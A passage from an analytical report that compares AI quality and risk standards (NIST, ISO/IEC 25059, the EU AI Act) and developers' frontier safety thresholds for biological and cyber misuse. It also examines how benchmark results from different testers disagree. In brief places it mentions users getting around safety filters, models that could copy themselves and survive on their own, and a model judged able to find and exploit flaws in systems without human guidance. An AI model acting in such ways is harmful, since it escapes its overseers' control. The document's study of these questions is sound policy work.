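The US framework from NIST is similar in this respect. Version 1.0, from January 2023, divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, an organisation selects metrics for the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. It also documents its test data, metrics and tools, and involves assessors who did not develop the system. One intended outcome is that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST states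 the framework does not prescribe.

Requiring organisations to document what they have not measured is a good idea, and ISO/IEC 9126 had nothing quite like it. Someone reading a firm's documents could learn that it had never tested for age discrimination, which a list of successful tests would not show. However, the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can keep these documents private.

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. This would change which topics NIST brings to an organisation's attention, but would not in itself change who chooses the metrics and the tolerance.

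### ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059 is the direct descendant of ISO/IEC 9126 among AI standards. It describes products, and it extends the quality model in ISO/IEC 25010, the successor to the old model, to AI systems. The 2023 edition adds several subcharacteristics to product quality:

- Functional adaptability is how well a system learns from data or from its earlier actions and uses what it has learned.
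- Robustness is how well it keeps giving correct results when circumstances change.
- User controllability is how far a user can intervene in its functioning.
- Transparency is how far people receive appropriate information about it.
- Intervenability is how far an operator can step in, in time to prevent harm.

It also extends quality in use, adding transparency again and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks. These additions make sense because ISO/IEC 9126 assumed that software behaves the same until somebody changes it, while some AI systems go on learning after their release. But the new definitions leave as much open as the old ones did. To test intervenability, an evaluator has to decide how many seconds the operator has to intervene, which depends on whether the system drives a car or sorts job applications.

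ISO/IEC 25059 contains no formulas or target values. The guidance to ISO/IEC 42001 mentions it as one possible basis for performance criteria and refers readers to a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, for measures such as F1. A technical specification has a lower status than an International Standard, as did the technical reports that contained the measures for ISO/IEC 9126.

Measures for other kinds of AI are less advanced. The AIQI Consortium expects further drafts with measures for particular fields, including ways to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as facts. It also reports that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a developer retrains a model. This gap is serious because the firm's F1 score of 0.8 might not hold after the next update. Until such a standard exists, the firm must decide how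 often to repeat the test and how large a drop matters.

### Acceptable risk and appropriate accuracy in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a law, so the firm cannot simply decide not to adopt it. Its strictest duties, short of outright bans, apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which come with their own code of practice.)

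Two of these duties would need a number before anyone could test them. The first, in Article 9 on risk management, is that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", in the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The sentence does not specify who judges. In practice the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has to judge first because it runs the risk management process, though a regulator can disagree later.

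The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". An earlier version of the Act would have required this as far as possible, leaving providers less room to stop at a level they considered acceptable. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic acceptance thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act thus makes it a legal duty to set criteria before testing, as in ISO/IEC 14598, but again leaves the provider to choose the values.

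The second duty, in Article 15, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. This helps buyers more than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 does, because an employer can read what the provider measured and the results. But the employer still can't compare two hiring systems if one provider declares an F1 score and the other declares the share of suitable applicants found.

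### What the harmonised standards may add

The legislators expected harmonised standards to make these words more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. Where applicable, the standards must contain testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria".

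The Commission wants specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels. The provider therefore still chooses both the measure and the value. In a separate paragraph, the Commission also requires the standards to establish, where justified, metrics for certain kinds of AI system, to measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels". A committee could use this to set a common measure and a minimum for hiring systems, or it could decide that no such level is justified and leave both choices to the provider.

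The Commission also defines "accuracy" unusually broadly, as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. The warning is useful because a system that rejected all 1,000 applicants in the earlier example would still have a statistical accuracy of 80 percent, since 800 of them were unsuitable. But the broad definition also gives a provider more measures to reasonably choose from.

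The standards are late. The Commission first requested them in 2023, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission then moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital laws. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal.

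The new standard EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and it isn't specific to any sector. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" seems overstated, because it is much closer in kind to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a product standard with a pass mark. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

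The same draft explains that "quality" here means compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers, whereas under ISO/IEC 9126 it depended on users' needs. The law is a firmer basis, but it uses the inexact terms "acceptable" and "appropriate". A provider who wants to know how accurate a hiring system must be will need the standards on accuracy and risk management. When EN 18286 came out, CEN-CENELEC had not yet published these or any of the other standards for the Act. A presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, so following EN 18286 does not settle whether a system is accurate enough.

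A catalogue entry shows that the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but this does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions, and ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act define risk differently. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a missed sales target is a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under the Act.

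The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The legislators gave the late standards as one of the reasons. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

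### Reasons for flexibility and objections to it

In the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC give their reasons for leaving choices to each organisation. Organisations differ in size, structure and objectives, AI has many uses, and governance has to be balanced against innovation. The standard is for any organisation that provides or uses AI, so it has to suit very different ones. The European Commission argues more narrowly that standards can't always consider each intended purpose, and that when they can't, they should at least offer providers a range of technical solutions to choose from.

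These are good reasons against a single accuracy limit for all AI, but weaker reasons against a common measure for systems with the same purpose. Two suppliers of hiring software may differ in size and structure, but an applicant suffers the same harm if either system wrongly rejects them. The Commission seems to accept this, since its request allows metrics and levels specific to certain systems.

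In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council raise one objection to open duties: they want timely standards and guidance to reduce the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. But the same regulation withdraws the Commission's power to impose a common template for post-market monitoring plans, in which providers set out how they will monitor a system after its release. The legislators wanted providers to be able to tailor monitoring to their organisation, so the Commission will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers will probably find this easier, but a regulator who wants to compare ten hiring systems may receive ten differently organised sets of data.

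A second objection is based on the AIQI Consortium's distinction between ISO/IEC 42001, which is mainly about an organisation's practices, and the AI Act, which is about individual AI systems and their safety. ISO/IEC would be unlikely to dispute this distinction, so the objection applies to people who treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a product is safe.

ISO/IEC gave two reasons for the gaps in ISO/IEC 9126, immature measures and differing needs. Both apply to AI, but to varying degrees. There is no agreed way to check a model after retraining, so a committee would struggle to fix a measure for that now. The formula for F1, however, is well established. A committee could require F1 for hiring systems, perhaps together with the share of suitable applicants found, and still leave the minimum values open.

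### Fixed and open parts

In the table, "open" means that the organisation decides. The last column shows whether the document provides for a check by someone outside the organisation.

| Document | Categories | Measures | Measurement procedure | Target values | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 9126 | Six characteristics, 27 subcharacteristics | Optional catalogue | Mostly open | Open | Optional, under ISO/IEC 14598 |
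| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes, 38 reference controls, 11 optional objectives | Open, but the organisation must choose some | Open, but must ensure valid results | Open, but the organisation must set risk criteria | Optional certification of the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Steps of risk management, with AI objectives and risk sources | Open | Open | Open | None |
| NIST framework | Four functions | Open, with a record of unmeasured risks | Open, with a record of tests and tools | Open | Voluntary use of independent assessors |
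| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics and subcharacteristics for AI systems | None supplied | None supplied | None supplied | None |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Risk, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Provider chooses; must declare accuracy metrics | Open unless a standard supplies one | "Acceptable" risk, "appropriate" accuracy | By the provider or an outside body, depending on the system |
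| Accuracy standards requested by the Commission | Accuracy, as the ability to perform the intended task | Provider selects; common metrics for some systems where justified | Testing procedures where applicable | Provider selects and declares; common levels possible for some systems | Methods for assessing compliance where applicable |

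## Frontier AI safety frameworks in which each developer sets its own thresholds

A firm that sells hiring software in the EU largely decides for itself how many suitable applicants its system may wrongly reject. The developers of the most capable AI models make the same kind of decision about much larger harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Each publishes its decisions in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

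No government required the first framework. Developers have since promised to set thresholds, and a European code and a Californian law have strengthened that commitment. None of these texts sets a common threshold for all developers.

### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also committed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

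The companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations and to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. How strict this promise is depends on where each company sets its thresholds.

The text even lets the companies choose the type of threshold, which they can define by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. One company could promise to act when a model can design a dangerous virus, and another when it estimates that its model has more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. Both would have kept the promise to set thresholds, but it would take much more work to tell which threshold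 was stricter.

Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. The UK government announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The companies wrote that their approaches may change because of the "evolving state of the science". ISO/IEC gave much the same reason for leaving the measures out of the 1991 edition of ISO/IEC 9126.

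### The EU code and the Californian law

Under the EU's AI Act, the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Providers choose whether to sign the code.

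Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. They also commit to using those criteria to decide whether to develop a model further, release it or use it. Each provider decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the provider must compare its risks with measurable tiers that are based on the model's capabilities and set before the decision.

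CSET regards the timing as critical, because a provider that has written down its criteria can't adjust them to suit a model it is about to release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same point. The rule, like the one in ISO/IEC 14598, works well against quiet changes to the criteria but less well against a developer that openly rewrites them between models.

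California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its framework requirement covers developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation and whose annual revenue is above $500 million. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which it uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

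The law defines catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not specify how capable a model must be before the developer acts, or how probable the harm must be, beyond requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material". In its findings, the legislature calls for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises the topics a framework must cover and leaves each developer to set its own thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

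Two other duties make the law stronger than the Seoul promise. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies with its framework, so it can break the law by ignoring its own threshold.

Holding developers to their own thresholds gives them a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to word them vaguely. If a developer promises to hold back any model that scores above 5 percent on some test, anyone with the results can tell if it releases one that scores 6 percent. But if it promises to act when a model gives "significant" help, it can usually argue that the help was not significant.

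The three texts also use thresholds for different purposes. The Seoul commitments use them to limit the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards, and the EU code's criteria also define what is acceptable. In SB 53, a threshold comes earlier in the process and triggers a duty, because the developer uses it to identify which models need safeguards. Most thresholds in the developers' own frameworks work this way too, so crossing one does not in itself make a model unacceptable.

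### Biological misuse in four frameworks

Biological weapons are the best risk to compare because nearly every developer covers them. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). The other entries describe Google DeepMind's framework as of September 2025 and xAI's as of August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used the same two versions in its comparison, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

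| Developer and category | Threshold | Evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Tests and other evidence, set out in a risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards at least as strong as the present "ASL-3" set |
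| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team | As above | As above | The same safeguards over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Automated tests and closer study by experts | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Safeguards before release |
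| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself | As above | As above | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning tests, then a closer assessment | An internal governance body | A reviewed safety case before general release, and tighter security |
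| xAI, weapons misuse | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | A test with a set of such questions | Designated risk owners | xAI may release the model |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that includes automatic filters on what the model will discuss, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

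The developers' categories agree fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish a beginner making a known weapon from an expert team making a new one, and a reader of one framework could find the matching passage in the other. ISO/IEC 9126 was also strongest at the level of categories. At more detailed levels, each developer has made its own choices.

Developers differ in how they describe the people a model might help. Anthropic's example of basic technical training is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI refers to anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, which might exclude a civil engineer. Google DeepMind describes people by their resources, not their education. A model that is very useful to biology graduates with no money but useless to rich people without a degree might therefore reach one developer's threshold and not another's.

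The frameworks are even vaguer about how much help a model must give. A post on OpenAI's 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that its High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's "significantly help". Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with a model and 6 succeed, while only 2 of another 100 succeed without it. The model has tripled the success rate, which sounds significant, but the increase is four percentage points and 94 of the 100 novices who used the model still failed. Two careful developers could each read their own framework correctly and still reach opposite conclusions from these figures.

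Help also has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Any help that the models of 2023 already gave would therefore count towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Both companies are right to fix a year, because if each new model were compared only with its current competitors, the whole industry could become steadily more dangerous without anyone crossing a threshold.

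Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Such differences make developers' risk assessments hard to compare, including Anthropic's own.

The consequences differ as well. Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The industry recommendation for non-novel weapons is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader who sees only the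 threshold could easily mistake the recommendation for a promise.

Anthropic's leaders may also decide to go ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks. If this is a major reason for the decision, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under both frameworks, a company's response to a threshold depends partly on its competitors' actions.

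### Which thresholds contain a number

xAI's threshold is the only one in the table that is a directly observable test result, and the only one that directly sets the line between passing and failing. A model passes if it answers 4 out of 100 restricted questions and fails if it answers 6.

This threshold is easy to check because it is a number, but it is not necessarily strict. If a model answers exactly 5 percent of such questions, each independently of the others, someone who asks 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). As with the measure of safely handled hazards in ISO/IEC's draft, the test result also depends on how hard the testers try, since any filter would catch crude questions but might miss carefully disguised ones.

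The footnotes to Anthropic's thresholds include some numbers. For example, a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars, and the specialists whom the model would replace are few, "e.g., hundreds" in the world. These figures make the threat clearer and rule out some interpretations, such as a lone amateur. But they describe the people in the scenario, not the test score that would show that the model can do a specialist's work.

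Like California's SB 53, OpenAI's framework quantifies harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which sets its limit at 50 deaths, and still fall far short of OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's policy sets no number of deaths. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves definitions such as California's to separate compliance documents, so anyone checking Anthropic's conduct has to know which document applies.

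Google DeepMind's threshold, in the 2025 version, has no figure for the amount of help or for the scale of harm.

In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society about a common standard for risk tiers. The participants favoured numerical tiers that link a dangerous capability to its expected harm, and systematic qualitative models where numerical ones don't work. They pointed to nuclear safety and aviation, where such calculations are best practice. AI Frontiers observes that AI developers typically estimate what a model can do, but not the risk it poses.

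A less capable model with no safeguards may be more dangerous than a more capable model with strong ones, so a capability threshold alone could identify the wrong model as the greater danger. However, estimating risk requires a figure for how many people would try to misuse the model, and a developer probably couldn't get a reliable one for an attack that has never happened.

### What outsiders can learn from the texts

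The Future of Life Institute's comparison puts passages from each framework next to the relevant measure of the EU code. It has columns for eight companies but lists frameworks for only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other three are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, promised in Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025, but the Seoul commitments contain no penalty for missing the date.

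The institute summarises the code's Measure 4.1 as a demand for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. The biological thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as worded, meet this criterion poorly, because each becomes measurable only after the developer has chosen a test and decided what score counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". A companion table, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), covers who makes the decisions. Outsiders can check this part of a framework more easily, because they only need to find out whether the company has an officer with the stated duties.

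Two other projects have worked on the common structure. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches companies' existing practices to the code's safety and security measures. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template that any developer can use as a starting point. It draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on METR's survey of elements common to existing policies, such as capability thresholds and security for the model itself. The template includes both sample wording and placeholders, with sections on accepting risks and on how soon the developer expects to reach higher tiers. METR does not present it as an ideal framework.

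A template like this will make frameworks easier to read side by side, but it can't make their thresholds equivalent, just as two firms could use identical ISO/IEC 9126 headings and reach opposite verdicts on the same product. To find out whether Anthropic or OpenAI is stricter about biological misuse, someone would have to put a single model through both procedures and compare what the two companies decided.

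Comparing the texts also takes judgement. When six people sorted software defects into the categories of ISO/IEC 9126, they often disagreed, and deciding whether a paragraph of policy is "clear and measurable" is hardly easier. A ranking of frameworks is more convincing if several people have scored them separately and published how often they agreed.

### How the thresholds have changed

Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023 and records the reasons for each in a changelog.

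The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to test its models every three months, use 1 percent of the training computation to draw out a model's full abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and reported several shortfalls, including that its latest tests were three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these shortfalls had put the safety of its models in doubt.

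Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed or relaxed these numbers. The interval between tests became six months of improvements to a model, or a fourfold increase in effective computation. Anthropic dropped the buffer because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to determine its size. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, rather than show that it passed tests named in advance. According to Anthropic, predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and testing every three months had kept its staff from developing better methods.

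These reasons are plausible and a three-day delay hardly matters, but the company could report it only because the policy specified three months. The new wording makes it much harder for anyone, including the company itself, to tell when it has fallen short. The same version also demoted the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and preparation instead of stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities originally described did not call for those safeguards.

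In March 2025, however, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Two months later, version 2.2 kept the thresholds but narrowed the safeguards they triggered, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from an employee stealing the model.

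The largest change came with version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic had previously tied each threshold to required safeguards, which were meant to reduce risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that the company would not follow. It thought that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

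Anthropic changed its biological threshold in May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, records that the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist in the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification and wrote in its changelog that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

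It may well do so, but the two descriptions don't cover the same models. Imagine a model that cuts an expert team's work from five years to two, though the team still needs its specialist. It clearly assists the team, so it could have reached the old threshold, but it does not replace the specialist and would fall short of the new one. (Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for AI-accelerated research, in April and July 2026.)

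OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the reasons as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that a capability now had to meet five criteria before OpenAI would track it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or dropped important risk areas, and warned that the company's list of changes was incomplete. If the list is incomplete, outsiders have to compare the two versions line by line to find every change.

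In the summer of 2026, after tests and expert assessments of a new model, Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated all its earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached Critical because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

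So a threshold without a number can still lead a company to act on uncertainty, before it has proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, described how the company was extending its monitoring and security. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Also on 18 August, it emerged that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, two weeks before it declared that Astra had crossed one of the existing thresholds. If the changes are material, SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish them with a justification, but it does not require the new thresholds to be as strict as the old ones.

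## Whether AI measurements made under open standards agree

The leading AI developers word their biological thresholds differently. These differences would matter less if the developers all ran the same tests and responded to the results in the same way.

Organisations can differ in three ways. They may measure different things. For example, one supplier of hiring software may count the suitable applicants its system finds, while another checks whether its system treats older applicants fairly. They may measure the same thing differently, for example by calculating F1 on different kinds of job application. Or they may accept different results, so that one supplier releases a system with an F1 of 0.8 while another keeps working on a system with the same score.

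Most of the evidence on AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Developers mostly run these for their own reasons, not to conform to a standard. The data therefore show how much practice varies when nobody fixes the measures, but not whether adopting a framework standard reduces that variation.

### What developers measure and report

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies tended to publish results for their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a high test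 score means much less if the model has already seen the answers.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the scores are hard to compare over time because Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators, added companies and gathered the information themselves for six companies. Some of the decline is still real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. They may also have been more open before they signed.

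Developers report unevenly even on biological and chemical risks, which nearly all frontier safety frameworks cover. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but they included many others inconsistently, and a few were in none of the reports.

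Developers also have no common set of benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that developers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their models do best. The developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, published no score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. An outsider can't tell whether they never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result.

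A common set of measures has emerged without any law or standard requiring it, because one independent company, Artificial Analysis, tests everyone's models and publishes the results on a public leaderboard. SIG made maintainability ratings comparable in the same way. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the leaderboard covered 548 model configurations in July 2026, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Thirteen of its benchmarks had scores for at least 60 models each. Coverage was thinner for benchmarks of economically useful work, which had scores for only 96 configurations.

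*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection of published results, about 102,000 from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers can rarely check a score against a second measurement. This doesn't prove that organisations measure different things, because a leaderboard that runs 500 models through the same test counts as the only reporter for all 500.

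Developers were the only source for a smaller share of results on safety benchmarks than on others. The share was 0.8 percent for safety, compared with 15.1 percent for benchmarks of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Independent testers are therefore fairly active on safety where a public benchmark exists. Their work helps less with a frontier safety framework if the developer relies on private tests.

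### When two parties test the same model

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (52 percent), the scores differed by more than 5 percent, the limit the researchers had set. Among all combinations of model and benchmark reported by more than one organisation, the share was only 7.2 percent, probably because many of those organisations had not published the same measure. The limit is not adjusted for chance, which can easily move a score by 5 percent on a short test.

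In a joint exercise in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI safety institutes each tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The American institute reported 96.4 percent correct, the British 94.8 percent and the Singaporean 89.9 percent.

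The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. The differences came from how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and from the limit on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. Its test now marked 38 answers wrong per 1,000 problems, down from 101, so about 62 percent of the apparent mistakes were due to the test and not to the model's mathematics. A regulator with a target value of 95 percent would have rejected the model on Singapore's first result, accepted it on the second, and narrowly rejected it on the British result.

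The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. This time the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions:

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

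The results differed because the American institute had spent more time finding instructions that brought out the model's best performance, not because anyone had made a mistake. This is sensible for a test of dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker would do the same. A firm that wants to know how well the model will serve ordinary customers might learn more from the basic instructions. If the minimum had been 80, only the American institute would have accepted the model.

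The exercise covered one model and a few fairly easy benchmarks, so its figures don't show how large such gaps typically are. It does show that skilled testers can bring their results closer to agreement when they meet weekly and share their code and logs. Discussion also increased agreement among the people who sorted software defects under ISO/IEC 9126.

Readers usually can't trace a difference between scores to its cause from the published record. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 reported results for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and 96.5 percent lacked at least one. The limit on the length of the model's answers, one of the two settings behind the GSM8K gap, was missing from 95.6 percent. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average,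 and the developers none. Some developers may have described their settings in documents outside the collection, but people reading a leaderboard won't see those either.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), as the institutes' network is now called, describes a later exercise on agent safety. Institutes and government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the European Commission and the United Kingdom took part. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise with conversations, the highest rates had reached about 99 percent. The institute thinks agents may be harder to make safe, but warns that the two exercises differed in their models, topics and amounts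 of data. Because of these differences, the drop from 99 to 57 percent does not establish a decline.

Testing agents also requires judging what they did. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) agreed on the main features of an agent before testing whether it leaked sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. They note that automated and human graders may still disagree about the same behaviour because they see the task or its context differently.

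### How much the test software matters

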